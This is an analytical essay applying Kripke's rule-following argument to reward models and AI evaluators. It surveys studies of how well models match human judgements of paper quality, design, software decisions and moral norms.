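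David Lewis suggested that adding is more natural than quadding, since quadding means doing something different once the numbers get big, and that a person whose use fits both means the more natural one. This idea would quickly rule out "quood", and it has some appeal for machine learning because every learning method extends its data more readily in some ways than in others. But Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Naturalness also doesn't help with the two editors, since economy and richness of detail are both natural things to admire in a poem.

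### When is a machine malfunctioning?

Kripke considers someone who tries to answer the sceptic by building an adding machine and declaring that "plus" means whatever function the machine computes. He replies that the machine is finite and can break down, since gears slip and wires melt. If it prints 5 for 68 + 57, it may be a broken adding machine or a working quadding machine. Feser (2012) explains in *Kripke contra computationalism* that whether an output counts as a malfunction depends on which program the machine is running, which is what we were trying to find out. Kripke thinks the designer's intentions determine what counts as a malfunction, and a designer could even have meant to make use of a slipping gear.

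Philosophers disagree about how far this argument reaches. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* replies that the usual definition of what it means for a machine to compute a function survives these objections and need not be circular. *Does Kripke’s Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* says the argument threatens the definition of computers as machines that perform computations.

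Asking the designer what the output should be works well in practice for calculators, because an engineer can give the correct answer for any two numbers in advance. Developers of a reward model can't do this, because they can't write down what makes a response good, so they train the model on verdicts instead. When they say that an apology should not have raised the score, they rely on their own understanding of "good response", and the sceptic can ask what determines that understanding.

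### Acceptance by other people

Kripke, in an answer he attributes to Wittgenstein, concedes that no fact about a person makes her mean plus instead of quus. In his view, other people are still entitled to say that she means plus if her answers agree with theirs often enough and her wrong answers are not bizarre. Suppose a customer hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples", and the grocer counts out five red apples. Each can say that the other means five by "five", and both benefit from being able to rely on this. A man who had lived alone on an island since birth would have nobody to disagree with him, so whatever seemed right to him would be right. Among other people he could be wrong, because they could refuse to accept his answer.

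Kripke's account is only about when we may treat someone as following the same rule as the rest of us. He warns against reading it to mean that the correct sum is by definition the one most people would give. Nor does the account imply that a poem is good just because the editors accept it.

A learned evaluator does surprisingly well on this account. The magazine's model agreed with the editors on 90 of 100 poems. If an editor might also have reached the other ten verdicts, the model meets Kripke's conditions, which do not depend on what goes on inside the one who answers. If acceptance is enough, the editors can say that the model judges by their standard, on the same grounds they would use for a new assistant.

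Someone might object that the assistant, unlike the model, belonged to the practice before anyone counted her agreements. That depends on what made her a member. If it was agreement, the model can become a member in the same way. If it was something else, such as taking on commitments that others can hold her to, as Robert Brandom's account requires, then agreement was not what mattered.

It also matters whose acceptance counts. *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) describes symbols as renderings of social norms and allows the community from which a machine learns its symbols to include other machines. But if a hundred copies of the magazine's model accepted one another's verdicts, they would agree perfectly, and none could correct a mistake about birds that they all shared.

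Many philosophers deny that appealing to a community solves the problem, even for humans. Blackburn points out that a community's dispositions are finite too, so its members could all be quadding together. Whatever seems right to the community will also be right, as it was for the man on the island. Wright (1984) likewise holds that if we want meanings that fix correct use objectively, the community does no better in the end than a speaker with a private language. Blackburn adds that the islander could check his use of a word against signs he made in the past. An editor who worked alone for thirty years and reread her old decisions would be doing much the same. If that is enough for her to follow a rule, we can't say that a model fails to follow one merely because it has no community.

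John McDowell thinks that Kripke misread Wittgenstein from the start. Section 201 goes on to say that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding and that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". McDowell rejects the sceptic's assumption that an example, an instruction or a mental image has to be interpreted before anyone can act on it. On that assumption, each interpretation would need another, without end. A hiker who comes to a signpost follows it without interpreting it. She acts as others trained her to, and that training brought her into a custom of using signposts.

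A model also acts as its developers trained it to act. For McDowell, then, the question is whether training on verdicts can bring a model into a custom or only make its behaviour match one. He gives no test for telling which has happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alexander Miller, who builds on McDowell, holds that the notions of training, practice and custom already involve meaning and that philosophy cannot explain them further. He may be right, but this is more satisfying as an account of people, whom everyone already counts as members of the practice, than of a model, whose membership is in doubt.

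### What did training select for?

The philosopher Ruth Millikan offered an answer to Kripke that relies on neither interpretations nor a community. On her view, a heart is supposed to pump blood because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts keeping animals alive by pumping. A heart that fails to pump is malfunctioning, however strongly it is disposed to fail. In a 1990 paper Millikan extended this idea to rules, using the hoverfly as an example. When a male hoverfly sees a female pass, he turns to intercept her at an angle that depends on how fast her image moves across his eye. Even if no hoverfly has ever encountered a particular speed, there is still a turn he is supposed to make at that speed. The general rule explains how his ancestors caught their mates, and a quus-like exception for that speed would add nothing to the explanation.

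Millikan's account explains how something can be disposed to make mistakes, and it seems to suit trained models, since training also keeps what works. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière (2023) apply theories of this kind to language models. They argue that some models, especially those fine-tuned with RLHF, have the causal and historical links to the world that their internal states need to refer to things in it. Their argument is about reference, so even if it works for the word "sonnet", it leaves open what a model's training gives it the function of doing with the word "good".

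Burgess, discussing Kripke's criticism of functionalism in the philosophy of mind, notes that the Oxford English Dictionary defines a function as either an activity or a purpose. A reward model's activity is scoring texts. Its purpose could be what its developers intend it to do. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* takes this approach, arguing that artefacts have intended functions and that their malfunctions are a real part of the world. The developers presumably intend the model to recognise good responses. On Millikan's account, however, its purpose also depends on what training selected, which may be something else.

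Suppose the raters and the model can both see the poets' names, and the raters are a little too kind to famous poets. A model that ignored the names would judge the poems better but predict the raters' verdicts less well, so its loss would be higher and training would move it away from ignoring them. Training here selects for matching the raters, so the finished model is working properly when it overrates a weak sonnet by a famous poet, just as a heart is when it pumps. By the same reasoning, the model would be malfunctioning if it gave the sonnet the low score it deserved.

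Even if raters mostly respond to quality, so that a model that matches them must be detecting quality most of the time, two descriptions fit the history of selection equally well. Training kept the model because it detected good poems, or because it detected poems that raters like. Philosophers have long argued over a similar question about frogs, which snap at flies and also at other small dark things that move. They ask whether evolution selected frogs to catch flies or to catch small dark things. This is the sceptic's problem in a different form. Training distinguishes between the two descriptions only where they diverge in the training data, and there the loss is lower for a model that matches the raters.

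Developers and users also select among finished models. If the editors try three models for a year and keep the one whose choices they still respect after rereading the poems, they select for something closer to good judgement. But they can do this only because they can recognise, on reflection, that some of their first verdicts were wrong.

### Can a better test identify the rule?

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) use Kripke's argument to challenge how researchers test models. Researchers usually use cases held back from training, or cases that differ from the training data in some chosen way. In Barman and colleagues' view, success on such cases only adds to the finite record. They also argue that an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, while a model under test faces only a benchmark, "a frozen record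 of judgments about fixed cases".

They propose testing two abilities they think a learner needs to get from examples to a general rule. Abstraction is replacing particular values with variables, and recursion is applying a procedure repeatedly to its own results. In one abstraction test, a model is given a problem in which Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. It has to write her revenue as a formula, (a − b − c)d, and then apply its formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each.

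The researchers used 214 such pairs of problems. When two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, solved the second problem of each pair directly, they scored almost the same, 91.6% and 90.2%. When they had to use formulas they had written themselves, the larger model scored 86.9% and the smaller one 72.0%. These scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4% in what the researchers call the extended scale condition, although it required the same formulas. Of the 191 problems for which Qwen3-32B wrote the right formula, it solved 181 with the original numbers but only 90 at extended scale.

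For recursion, the researchers gave models an explicit rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of the sums right with 5-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. Even with 5 digits, it applied the rule correctly in only 24 of the 90 sums it got right. So a correct answer is weak evidence that a model used the intended rule, even when the rule is in the prompt.

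Another experiment shows how much a model's handling of new cases depends on factors other than the examples it was trained on. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on sums with numbers of up to 20 digits. With ordinary training it got 76% of such sums right, but none with 23- or 24-digit numbers. When they added position markers that helped it line up the columns, it got 34% of the longer sums right. The markers only made some ways of continuing from the examples easier to learn than others, and contained no instructions for carrying.

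These results come from open models released in 2024 and 2025, which are much weaker than the best systems of late 2026, and the researchers expect that tools or closer supervision could extend the range. Failure on long sums also doesn't clearly show that a model lacks a rule. People lose their place in 35-digit sums too, and we don't conclude that they mean something else by "plus". Success on such tests wouldn't refute the sceptic either, since a model that added perfectly up to 35 digits might still go wrong at 36. The most a test can do is make "plus" much more believable than "quus", and success would do that.

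Extending these tests to poems would be difficult. Barman and colleagues chose arithmetic and geometry because they could specify the correct answers independently, and they told the models which quantities to treat as variables. Most of the work of judging the 320-line poem is deciding which features matter, and a model's answers could be checked only against the judgements of people who have to make the same decision.

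The archive doesn't settle whether the long poem is good, either for the editors or for the model. If a sceptic concludes from this that the model has no standard, he has to say the same about the editors. Kripke's argument therefore can't show by itself that machines differ from people. The fact that a model only learned to match its raters doesn't show this either, because a student may learn to judge poems by winning her teacher's approval. She may still decide later that her teacher was wrong about long poems, and tell him why. If a model differs from her, the difference must lie in what she has besides the verdicts she learned from.

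## How closely do models match judgements of taste and quality?

The magazine's model agreed with its editors on 90 poems out of 100, but that figure was invented. Researchers have recently run real tests of this kind on research papers, posters, music videos and decisions in software projects. The meaning of a high score depends on whether the test's answer key comes from how a community received the work, what experts say about it, or how things later turned out.

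### Which paper will be cited more?

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* uses citation counts as the standard for judging papers. From 2.1 million papers in an online preprint archive, the researchers formed 720,341 pairs, matched by subfield and date, in which one paper had clearly more citations than the other. They trained language models to read the two titles, abstracts and dates, reason about them, and pick the more cited paper. Training raised the accuracy of a model with 30 billion parameters from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs, and from 71.7% to 83.1% on papers from 2025, which are later than any in the training pairs.

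The scoring was strict. The researchers showed the model each pair twice, once in each order, and counted an answer only if the model was right both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, and always picking the first paper would score zero. One small model scored only 5.3% before training, presumably because it mostly favoured one position. The test pairs were fairly easy, though, because the more cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more.

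The model seems to have learned more than which authors or topics are popular. It never saw the authors' names, and training still helped when both papers came from the same computer scientist or dealt with very similar topics. In those two tests, the 30-billion-parameter model and a smaller one gained between 8 and 12 percentage points. A version of the larger model trained only on computer science also improved in physics, from 64.4% to 70.9%, which suggests that it learned something about abstracts that correlates with citations in more than one field.

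This is less clearly taste. The model has to pick which paper "has a higher citation count", so it is making a forecast, like a person who says that most editors would accept a poem. In an example from the paper, the model picks a paper on an optimisation algorithm over one on generating training data, on the grounds that optimisation methods stay useful for longer in a fast-moving field. This is sensible reasoning about what other researchers will need, but someone who thought the algorithm was badly designed could reach the same answer in the same way.

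The researchers define a paper's potential impact as the citations it can be expected to collect over all time. They appeal to Hume, who looked for the standard of taste in the joint verdict of qualified judges. But citations come from everyone who writes papers, and people also cite work because they used its dataset or want to refute it. The researchers acknowledge that some papers become influential only after years of neglect. Their test on new papers could hardly detect such cases, because they counted citations in July 2026, when the papers were about seven to nineteen months old.

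The best evidence that the model learned more than citation habits comes from peer review. Although it had trained only on citations, it picked the paper with the higher review scores in 88.5% of pairs of machine-learning conference submissions, up from 76.8% before training. These pairs were also easy, because the researchers used only papers from the top and bottom tenths of each year's ratings, and the median gap within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The result shows that what attracts citations also helps to distinguish the best-reviewed papers from the worst, but it provides little evidence about the many papers in between.

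The researchers then used a smaller version of their judge as a reward model to train a second model to propose research ideas. By majority vote, three other language models preferred its ideas to those it produced before training for 81.5% of the starting papers. But these models were also answering the question about citations, and nobody carried out the proposed research. As the researchers suggest, a real test would require trying some of the ideas.

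### Where did the paper appear?

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* argues against using citations because they arrive years after anyone had to decide whether an idea was worth pursuing, and because they depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. The study instead uses the journal in which a paper appeared. With help from experts, the researchers sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". They then turned each paper into a short research pitch and trained models to predict the tier from it. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

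The models were trained on about 2,100 to 5,600 past pitches per field. On papers published after June 2025, the accuracy of the best model for each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. The strongest general-purpose models of early 2026 averaged about 32% across the fields.

In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members also took part. Each rated eight pitches, and they were right 36.2% of the time on average. Their majority verdict was right 41.6% of the time, excluding the 31 of 120 pitches on which they tied. Eleven general-purpose models averaged 31.1%. The best model trained on past papers, a small one with 4 billion parameters, reached 59.2%.

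The editors hardly agreed about the tiers. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.047. They agreed better on the rough order of the pitches, scoring 0.307 on a measure that gives credit for near misses. So they shared some sense of which pitches were better but set the boundaries between tiers differently. Neither seniority nor confidence predicted who would be right.

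Six of the eleven general-purpose models never put any pitch in the lowest tier, and one, Claude Opus 4.6, put 87% of them in the same tier. Yet when the researchers showed models two pitches and asked which was better, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.3%, where chance is 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% on this task before training on past papers and 84.3% afterwards. General-purpose models could apparently already predict fairly well which ideas the field would rank higher. Much of what the training added seems to have been information about where the field sets the boundaries between tiers.

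The pitches also left out most of what an editor would normally read, because the researchers removed the methods, the results and the author and journal names to isolate the quality of the idea. But the journals had judged whole papers. If a journal accepted a paper with a dull question because its data were exceptionally good, an editor on the panel who correctly found the question dull would be marked wrong. The trained models had seen thousands of such pitches with their tiers, so they could learn what a pitch reveals about the rest of the paper, while the editors relied on a rubric and their experience.

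When the researchers cut the pitches down to short statements of the idea, the trained GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but a much smaller model's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. Models trained on management papers scored between 32% and 38% on average in the other seven fields. A model trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the new papers, against 58.3% for the same model trained on recent ones. The model trained on the older papers called too many of the new ones exceptional, which the researchers attribute to rising competition for space in journals.

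The researchers suggest using these models for triage rather than to replace peer review, because the models' confidence helped indicate which predictions were right. The most confident tenth of predictions was right 94.6% of the time on average across the fields. The researchers also warn that a journal's tier is only a proxy for merit and that models may inherit a bias towards incremental work. They have tested the approach only in the social sciences, and compared it with human experts only in management.

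### Better judgement or better forecasting?

Suppose a bookmaker predicts the winner of a literary prize more reliably than any member of the jury could. That wouldn't lead us to put him on the jury. He has shown that he knows what juries choose, and he could know this without caring for novels or even reading them.

The management model resembles the bookmaker because its answers are checked against where papers were published. By that standard, an editor who sees a fine idea in a paper from a low-tier journal is wrong, even if the whole field agrees with her ten years later.

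But the model saw only the pitch and had no access to gossip, so whatever it relied on was in the text and had some connection with what journals accept. Training on thousands of decisions can also average out much of the luck in any one of them, as it can with raters' errors. If what remains is the field's considered view, predicting that view may apply the field's standard better than asking one editor. The researchers draw this conclusion, and they describe scientific taste as something that belongs partly to institutions and that no individual can fully put into words.

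Averaging will not remove a bias that the journals share, such as a distrust of unfamiliar ideas, just as it did not help with the raters who were too impressed by long poems. To tell judgement from forecasting, we need cases in which the institution was later found to be wrong, such as papers that good journals rejected and the field came to admire. A good judge would have rated these papers highly from the start, while a model that only forecasts journals' decisions would have rated them low and received a higher accuracy score for doing so.

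The editors evidently knew something that the models did not, because they were often right where the models were wrong. On the 89 pitches without a tie, at least one of the two groups, the editors' majority or a pair of trained models, was right 77.5% of the time, well above either group alone. Nobody could reach that accuracy in practice by always choosing the group that was right, because this requires knowing the answer.

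The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason step by step before naming a tier. It reached 40.3% accuracy, while the models that output only a tier reached 55.0% to 59.2%. The researchers think this kind of judgement is easier to learn from examples than from reasoning in words. However, they tried only one reasoning set-up, and the citation model did well while reasoning, so the question is far from settled. If they are right, a magazine that chose its model for accuracy alone would get one that could not explain why a poem was rejected.

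### Do models agree with designers?

For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked experts directly instead of using records. They recruited ten professional designers, in two groups of five, to compare images that four image generators had made for the same brief, such as a flyer or a logo. The designers judged the images by nine criteria in all, including colour harmony, typography and overall preference, with 80 briefs for each criterion.

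The researchers then measured how often existing AI systems matched the majority judgement of five designers. The best of nine systems, HPSv2.1, did so 54.3% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. HPSv2.1 is a scoring model trained on over 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images. Most public data of this kind concern photograph-like pictures, where people mainly notice things like distorted anatomy. HPSv2.1's poor score suggests that even a very large set of human judgements may be of little use for judging another kind of work.

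Six of the nine systems were general-purpose models that can process images, and these also often chose an image by its position, regardless of content. When the researchers swapped the two images, the models chose the same position again for 44% to 87% of pairs, depending on the model. Part of their apparent bad taste is therefore a failure to compare the images at all. On the remaining pairs, they agreed with the designers 55% to 66% of the time.

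The designers also often disagreed. All five agreed on 17.3% of pairs, while they split four to one on 36.1% and three to two on 46.6%. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a single designer agrees with the majority 74.1% of the time and treat this as a ceiling for models. But their formula counts the designer's own vote as part of the majority, so five people choosing by coin toss would each agree with the majority 69% of the time on average.

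We can correct for this by comparing each designer with the other four. When the panel is unanimous, every designer agrees with the rest. When it splits four to one, four of the five do. When it splits three to two, the two in the minority disagree with the rest, and the other three each face a two-two tie, which we can count as half an agreement. Together this gives

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 ≈ 0.60.

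A designer therefore agrees with her colleagues about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model on the designers' own choices, and it reached 61.1%. They describe the model as some way below a human designer, but on this calculation it does about as well as one. This is a modest achievement, because designers agree with each other only a little more often than chance.

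The designers agreed most on whether the image correctly showed the text that the brief asked for, which was the question closest to one of fact, and least on colour harmony. The researchers argue that the rest of the disagreement is individual variation around a weak shared ranking rather than a split between rival camps, because majority preferences rarely formed a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), as they did among the three groups of poetry readers. However, two rival camps would not produce cycles either, because the larger camp would win every vote, so the designers may still be divided into two camps.

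The evidence on literary judgement also suggests that it matters whose verdicts one uses. *Understanding Machine Taste* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies of how models evaluate images and creative writing, and reports that models pick up some real aesthetic signals but can differ substantially from experts. It also cites a 2025 study by Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, which attributes conflicting evaluations of AI-written fiction and other creative writing to features of the texts and the profiles of the readers. If professional writers and casual readers want different things from a story, no model can match both, so a magazine would have to decide whose verdicts it wants before it could assess its model.

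### How did things turn out?

Outcomes can settle some questions without anyone's opinion. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that work on long software and machine-learning tasks, and defines "taste" as the ability to make good decisions whose effects appear only later. An agent repairing a program might have to choose between patching one function and rewriting the module around it. If one attempt patched the function and failed while another rewrote the module and succeeded, the records show which choice worked better.

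The researchers built 502 questions from such points. Some came from pairs of attempts that diverged, and others from single attempts in which the agent abandoned one approach and succeeded with another. The tested model sees the task, the work up to the decision and the two options, but nothing afterwards. An answer counts only if the model chooses correctly with the options in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%.

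A single outcome can be misleading, because a good decision may fail through careless execution. Pan and colleagues therefore had several language models read the full records, and kept a question only if all of them confirmed that the outcome supported the label. They also dropped questions that all the models could answer from the wording of the options alone. Only 10.8% of the 4,657 candidate questions remained. Two human reviewers later examined 100 of these questions. After seeing how the attempts turned out, they agreed with the label in 170 of the 172 judgements in which they preferred one option.

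The models did worst where the decision called for the most foresight. They averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was visible at the time of the decision, but 21.0%, slightly below random guessing, when the deciding evidence appeared only after substantial further work. Giving two of the models more room to reason hardly changed their scores. These results don't prove that a better judge would have succeeded, since some cases may have offered too little evidence. Experience did seem to help, since a model that learned from the explanations of a teacher that knew the right answers made better decisions on new tasks.

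Outcomes are a good standard for checking judgements of quality when people agree on what success is. Passing a set of tests is a reasonable definition of success for a program, although Pan and colleagues note that clumsy code may pass the same tests as elegant code. Poems have no equivalent test. Checking which poems people still read in fifty years would again measure reception, just over a longer period.

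The scores in these studies are hard to compare without knowing the answer keys and what guessing would achieve:

| Right answer | Guessing | Existing models | Model trained on similar answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The more cited paper | 25% | 81.6% (GPT-5.4) | 82.7% | – |
| The journal's tier, in management | 25% | 31.1% (average of eleven) | 59.2% | 41.6% (editors' majority) |
| The choice of most designers | 50% | 54.3% (best of nine) | 61.1% | about 60% (one designer) |
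| The decision that worked | 25% | 59.7% (best of 14) | – | – |

Special training made the largest difference for journal tiers, where a model has to know how a particular field separates one tier from another. It made almost no difference for citations, where GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the specially trained model. Predicting which of two papers will be cited more may require little beyond a broad knowledge of research.

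### What does agreement among models show?

Some researchers test whether models agree with one another instead of scoring them against an answer key. Wang and colleagues had six versions of audio models compare songs by 14 K-pop girl groups, and 28 versions of video models compare the groups' music videos without sound. For each girl group, the researchers turned the comparisons into rankings and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. W ranged from 0.14 to 0.43 for songs and from 0.47 to 0.77 for videos.

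These figures understate the difference, because W tends to be higher when there are fewer judges. Unrelated rankings would give a W of about 0.17 with six judges but only 0.04 with 28. The average correlation between two models' rankings, calculated from W, is between −0.04 and 0.31 for songs and between 0.45 and 0.76 for videos.

The models might share a standard of what makes a good video, or they might have learned from the same material. Of the 28 versions, 24 belonged to the Qwen or InternVL series, so they can't be counted as 28 independent judges. Models from different families also agreed, but different companies may train on much of the same internet data. Training on the same material can easily produce agreement. The management models, all trained on the same past papers, agreed with one another (kappa between 0.50 and 0.60) far more than the editors did. They could all share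 the same mistake, like the hundred copies of the magazine's model.

Wang and colleagues also compared the models' rankings of videos with the number of YouTube views about a week after release. They found positive correlations for all three groups with data, but only the one for aespa, at 0.66, remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The rankings may have matched views because viewers and models both recognised good videos, because models had learned what popular videos look like, or because expensive sets impress everyone. The researchers withheld titles and told the models to ignore popularity, but this wouldn't remove a preference the models had already acquired in training. They warn that relying on such rankings could reinforce existing patterns of popularity.

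Human critics also read the same reviews and often attended the same schools, and we don't dismiss their agreement for that reason. It would count against them if they kept agreeing after someone pointed out that they were all just impressed by expensive sets. A similar test for models would show them the same choreography in a cheap studio and in a palace. If all 28 models preferred the palace by a wide margin, we would learn little about the dancing from their agreement. The K-pop study collected no human judgements, so it can't show whether people share the models' preferences.

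### How a test can mislead

A model can also score well on a test of taste without exercising taste. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at the company Chance AI describe a pilot that went wrong. They collected 250 pairs of works in visual design, branding, books and technology, and three human experts chose the better work in each pair.

The researchers then found that the preferred work was listed first in 95.6% of the pairs, so a program that always chose the first item would get that score without examining either work. Another program could score 91.2% by checking the filenames for a telltale word. A company that tested its model on these pairs could therefore have reported nearly perfect taste when the model was only using the order or the filenames.

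Shuffling the items and renaming the files easily fixes both faults, but a third was harder to fix. The pairs in branding, books and technology were probably too easy, since the experts agreed on them unanimously and all five models tested still got every pair right after the researchers shuffled the items. The models' scores differed only in visual design, where they ranged from about 84% to 91%. The book category was meant to cover the craft of prose as well as cover design, but a perfect score on pairs like these is almost no evidence of literary judgement, which matters most when experts are unsure about a work.

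These faults came to light because the researchers looked for them and published what they found. Other problems are harder to notice because they lie in the choice of judge. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DesignTaste*, compared AI-generated designs with works that had won professional awards. They wrote 403 briefs based on the winning works, had six image generators respond to each, and asked a single AI model to score all the images without knowing their source. All six generators scored below the award winners for originality. But one of them, ArtArk, beat the winners on average overall score, both for posters and for the other kinds of design. (The project's code is in an online repository under the name ArtArk-AI.)

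ArtArk may have made better designs than the prize-winners, or the AI judge may apply different standards from the prize juries. The overall scores fit both explanations. One check would be to have the judge score past winning and losing entries and see whether the winners score higher. If they don't, its scores are no guide to what the juries value. Even if they do, people who know posters would still have to look at the cases where the judge ranked ArtArk's designs first.

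## Do models that match moral verdicts track the reasons for them?

Someone can judge posters well without being able to say why one layout works better than another, but we expect a person who calls an action wrong to be able to point to what makes it wrong, such as a broken promise or an injury. If she points to a broken promise and it turns out that nobody promised anything, her verdict should change. So when a model matches people's moral verdicts, we can ask whether its verdicts depend on the same features of the case as theirs.

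*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, an early and much-discussed model trained on moral verdicts. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations. Delphi takes a short description of an action and returns a verdict such as "it's rude". On descriptions it had not seen, it gave the crowd's verdict 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, then a leading language model.

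Delphi's verdicts could change sensibly with the details. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, killing a bear to save a child was okay, and killing a bear to please a child was wrong. A model that reacted only to the word "killing" or only to "child" could not have produced this pattern. But the researchers picked these examples themselves, and they acknowledge that Delphi was prone to bias and inconsistency. If a verdict changes with the wording when the facts stay the same, it cannot depend only on the facts.

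Delphi's critics raised an objection that would apply even if the model made no mistakes. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that a model that fits its data well can give us roughly the information we would get by polling the people who supplied the data. On this argument, we have no reason to expect the model to do more than mimic those people, or to think it has learned a general sense of ethics.

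Jiang and colleagues reply that they meant Delphi to be descriptive. They appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed a procedure for ethics in 1951. On their reading, it starts from the considered opinions of many people. In his later version, we sometimes revise a theory to fit common moral opinion and sometimes reject a widely held opinion because it is unjust. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a first step in the part of the procedure that starts from common opinion.

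This reply amounts to conceding most of the critics' point, because the ability to reject a widely held opinion is part of what Delphi lacked. Delphi's output also obscured this limitation, because it read "it's wrong" when the training supported only "most raters would call this wrong". But the critics' word "mimic" is also incomplete. To predict raters' verdicts on new cases, a model has to detect whatever they respond to, and raters often respond to good reasons.

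### Predicting what people find appropriate

Later language models can predict such judgements without special training on them. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They had 555 Americans each rate 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and asked models to estimate the average rating of every scenario.

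GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and all 555 participants were further from the averages than that. Three models from later in 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each did better than at least 98% of the participants.

The models and the participants had different tasks, so this result doesn't by itself show that the models know the norms better than the people who live by them. The models predicted the average rating, while the participants gave their own ratings. Suppose ten people rate whistling on a bus, and five give it a 3 and five a 5. The average is 4, so all ten are off by one point, and a forecaster who says 4 is exactly right. The ten people need not be mistaken about whistling on a bus or about one another's views. They might all have said 4 if asked to guess the average.

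Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They defend the comparison by arguing that a rating of appropriateness is more an estimate of a shared standard than a personal preference. This is partly right, since people do try to work out what others would accept. But someone who thinks her society is too relaxed about flirting at work will give it a low rating on purpose, and the researchers count her dissent as an error. They themselves suggest asking people to predict the averages too.

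Winning at that task, even fairly, would not require holding any norm, just as the bookmaker did not need to care about novels to predict the jury's choice.

The models' mistakes are better evidence than their successes of whether they track reasons. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while people's average rating was 6.43. The researchers suggest that people were thinking of hymns and scripture, whereas the model treated reading as a private activity unsuited to a service. The model also rated mumbling at the movies at 1.27, while people's average was 4.00. Mumbling usually sounds like a fault, but in a cinema it disturbs others less than talking does. Someone who knows why people should be quiet there could work this out. These explanations are speculative, and GPT-5 overrated reading in church. Still, the four models' errors were positively correlated across the 555 scenarios, with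 coefficients from 0.29 to 0.60, so agreement among the models does not independently confirm that any of them is right.

The result also covers only one country and one kind of question. A later study used ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, and its title gives the main finding: *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026). *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) looks at how people respond when someone breaks a norm. Most of the proprietary models it tested judged wrongness much as people did. But models in general overestimated how much people intervene and punish, and missed their preference for restraint. A model can evidently judge correctly that an act is rude without judging correctly what that gives other people reason to do.

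### Competence or imitation?

A language model can reach a correct moral verdict by recognising what matters in a case or by drawing on many similar cases and their answers in its training data. That data includes a vast number of moral discussions, so the second explanation is always possible, and a correct verdict alone does not show that the model recognised what matters.

In 2026, Haas and colleagues published a roadmap in *Nature* for evaluating moral competence in language models. According to UAB, one author's university, they argue that current tests don't prove such competence, and that we need proof before relying on a model to decide, say, who receives an organ transplant. They want evidence of how and why a model responds as it does, because they think this is likely to be the best guide to whether it will keep responding well when many people use it. They also ask researchers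 to address what they call multidimensionality, which means that moral decisions depend on many factors at once, some moral and some not.

Few existing tests provide such evidence. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer, such as the judgement of crowd workers or experts. *Beyond Verdicts* argues that many moral questions have no single reference answer, because reasonable people disagree about them. It proposes assessing instead whether a model is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts stay within an acceptable range, it can justify them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable.

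### Changing a fact that matters

One way to test whether a model tracks the reasons for a verdict is to change a single fact in a case and ask again. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) does this with 22 models. In one case, a criminal gang has kidnapped hostages, and the model must choose whether to kill the gang's leader, which is the only way to save them. In the changed version, the hostages are "your family".

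The researchers put each version to a model 60 times, using three forms of the question, both orders of the options and ten repetitions of each combination. Suppose a model chooses to kill the leader in 18 of 60 answers about the strangers and in 24 of 60 about the family. The probability of that choice rises by 10 percentage points, from 30% to 40%. The model still refuses in most answers, so a test that recorded only its most common verdict would show no change.

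The model may have chosen to kill more often in the family version because it gives weight to family ties, or because any extra emotional content would have had that effect. To test this, we could keep the hostages as strangers and put a short story about a foul smell before the case. If the model still chooses to kill in about 18 of 60 answers, the shift in the family version probably has something to do with the family. If the number rises to 24, we can't attribute the shift to the family tie, because the story about the smell has the same effect.

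Passing this check can show that a model responds to a consideration, but it takes a moral argument to show that the model's judgment should have changed at all. Some philosophers think that we may do more to protect our families than to protect strangers, and others think that the hostages' lives count equally whoever they are.

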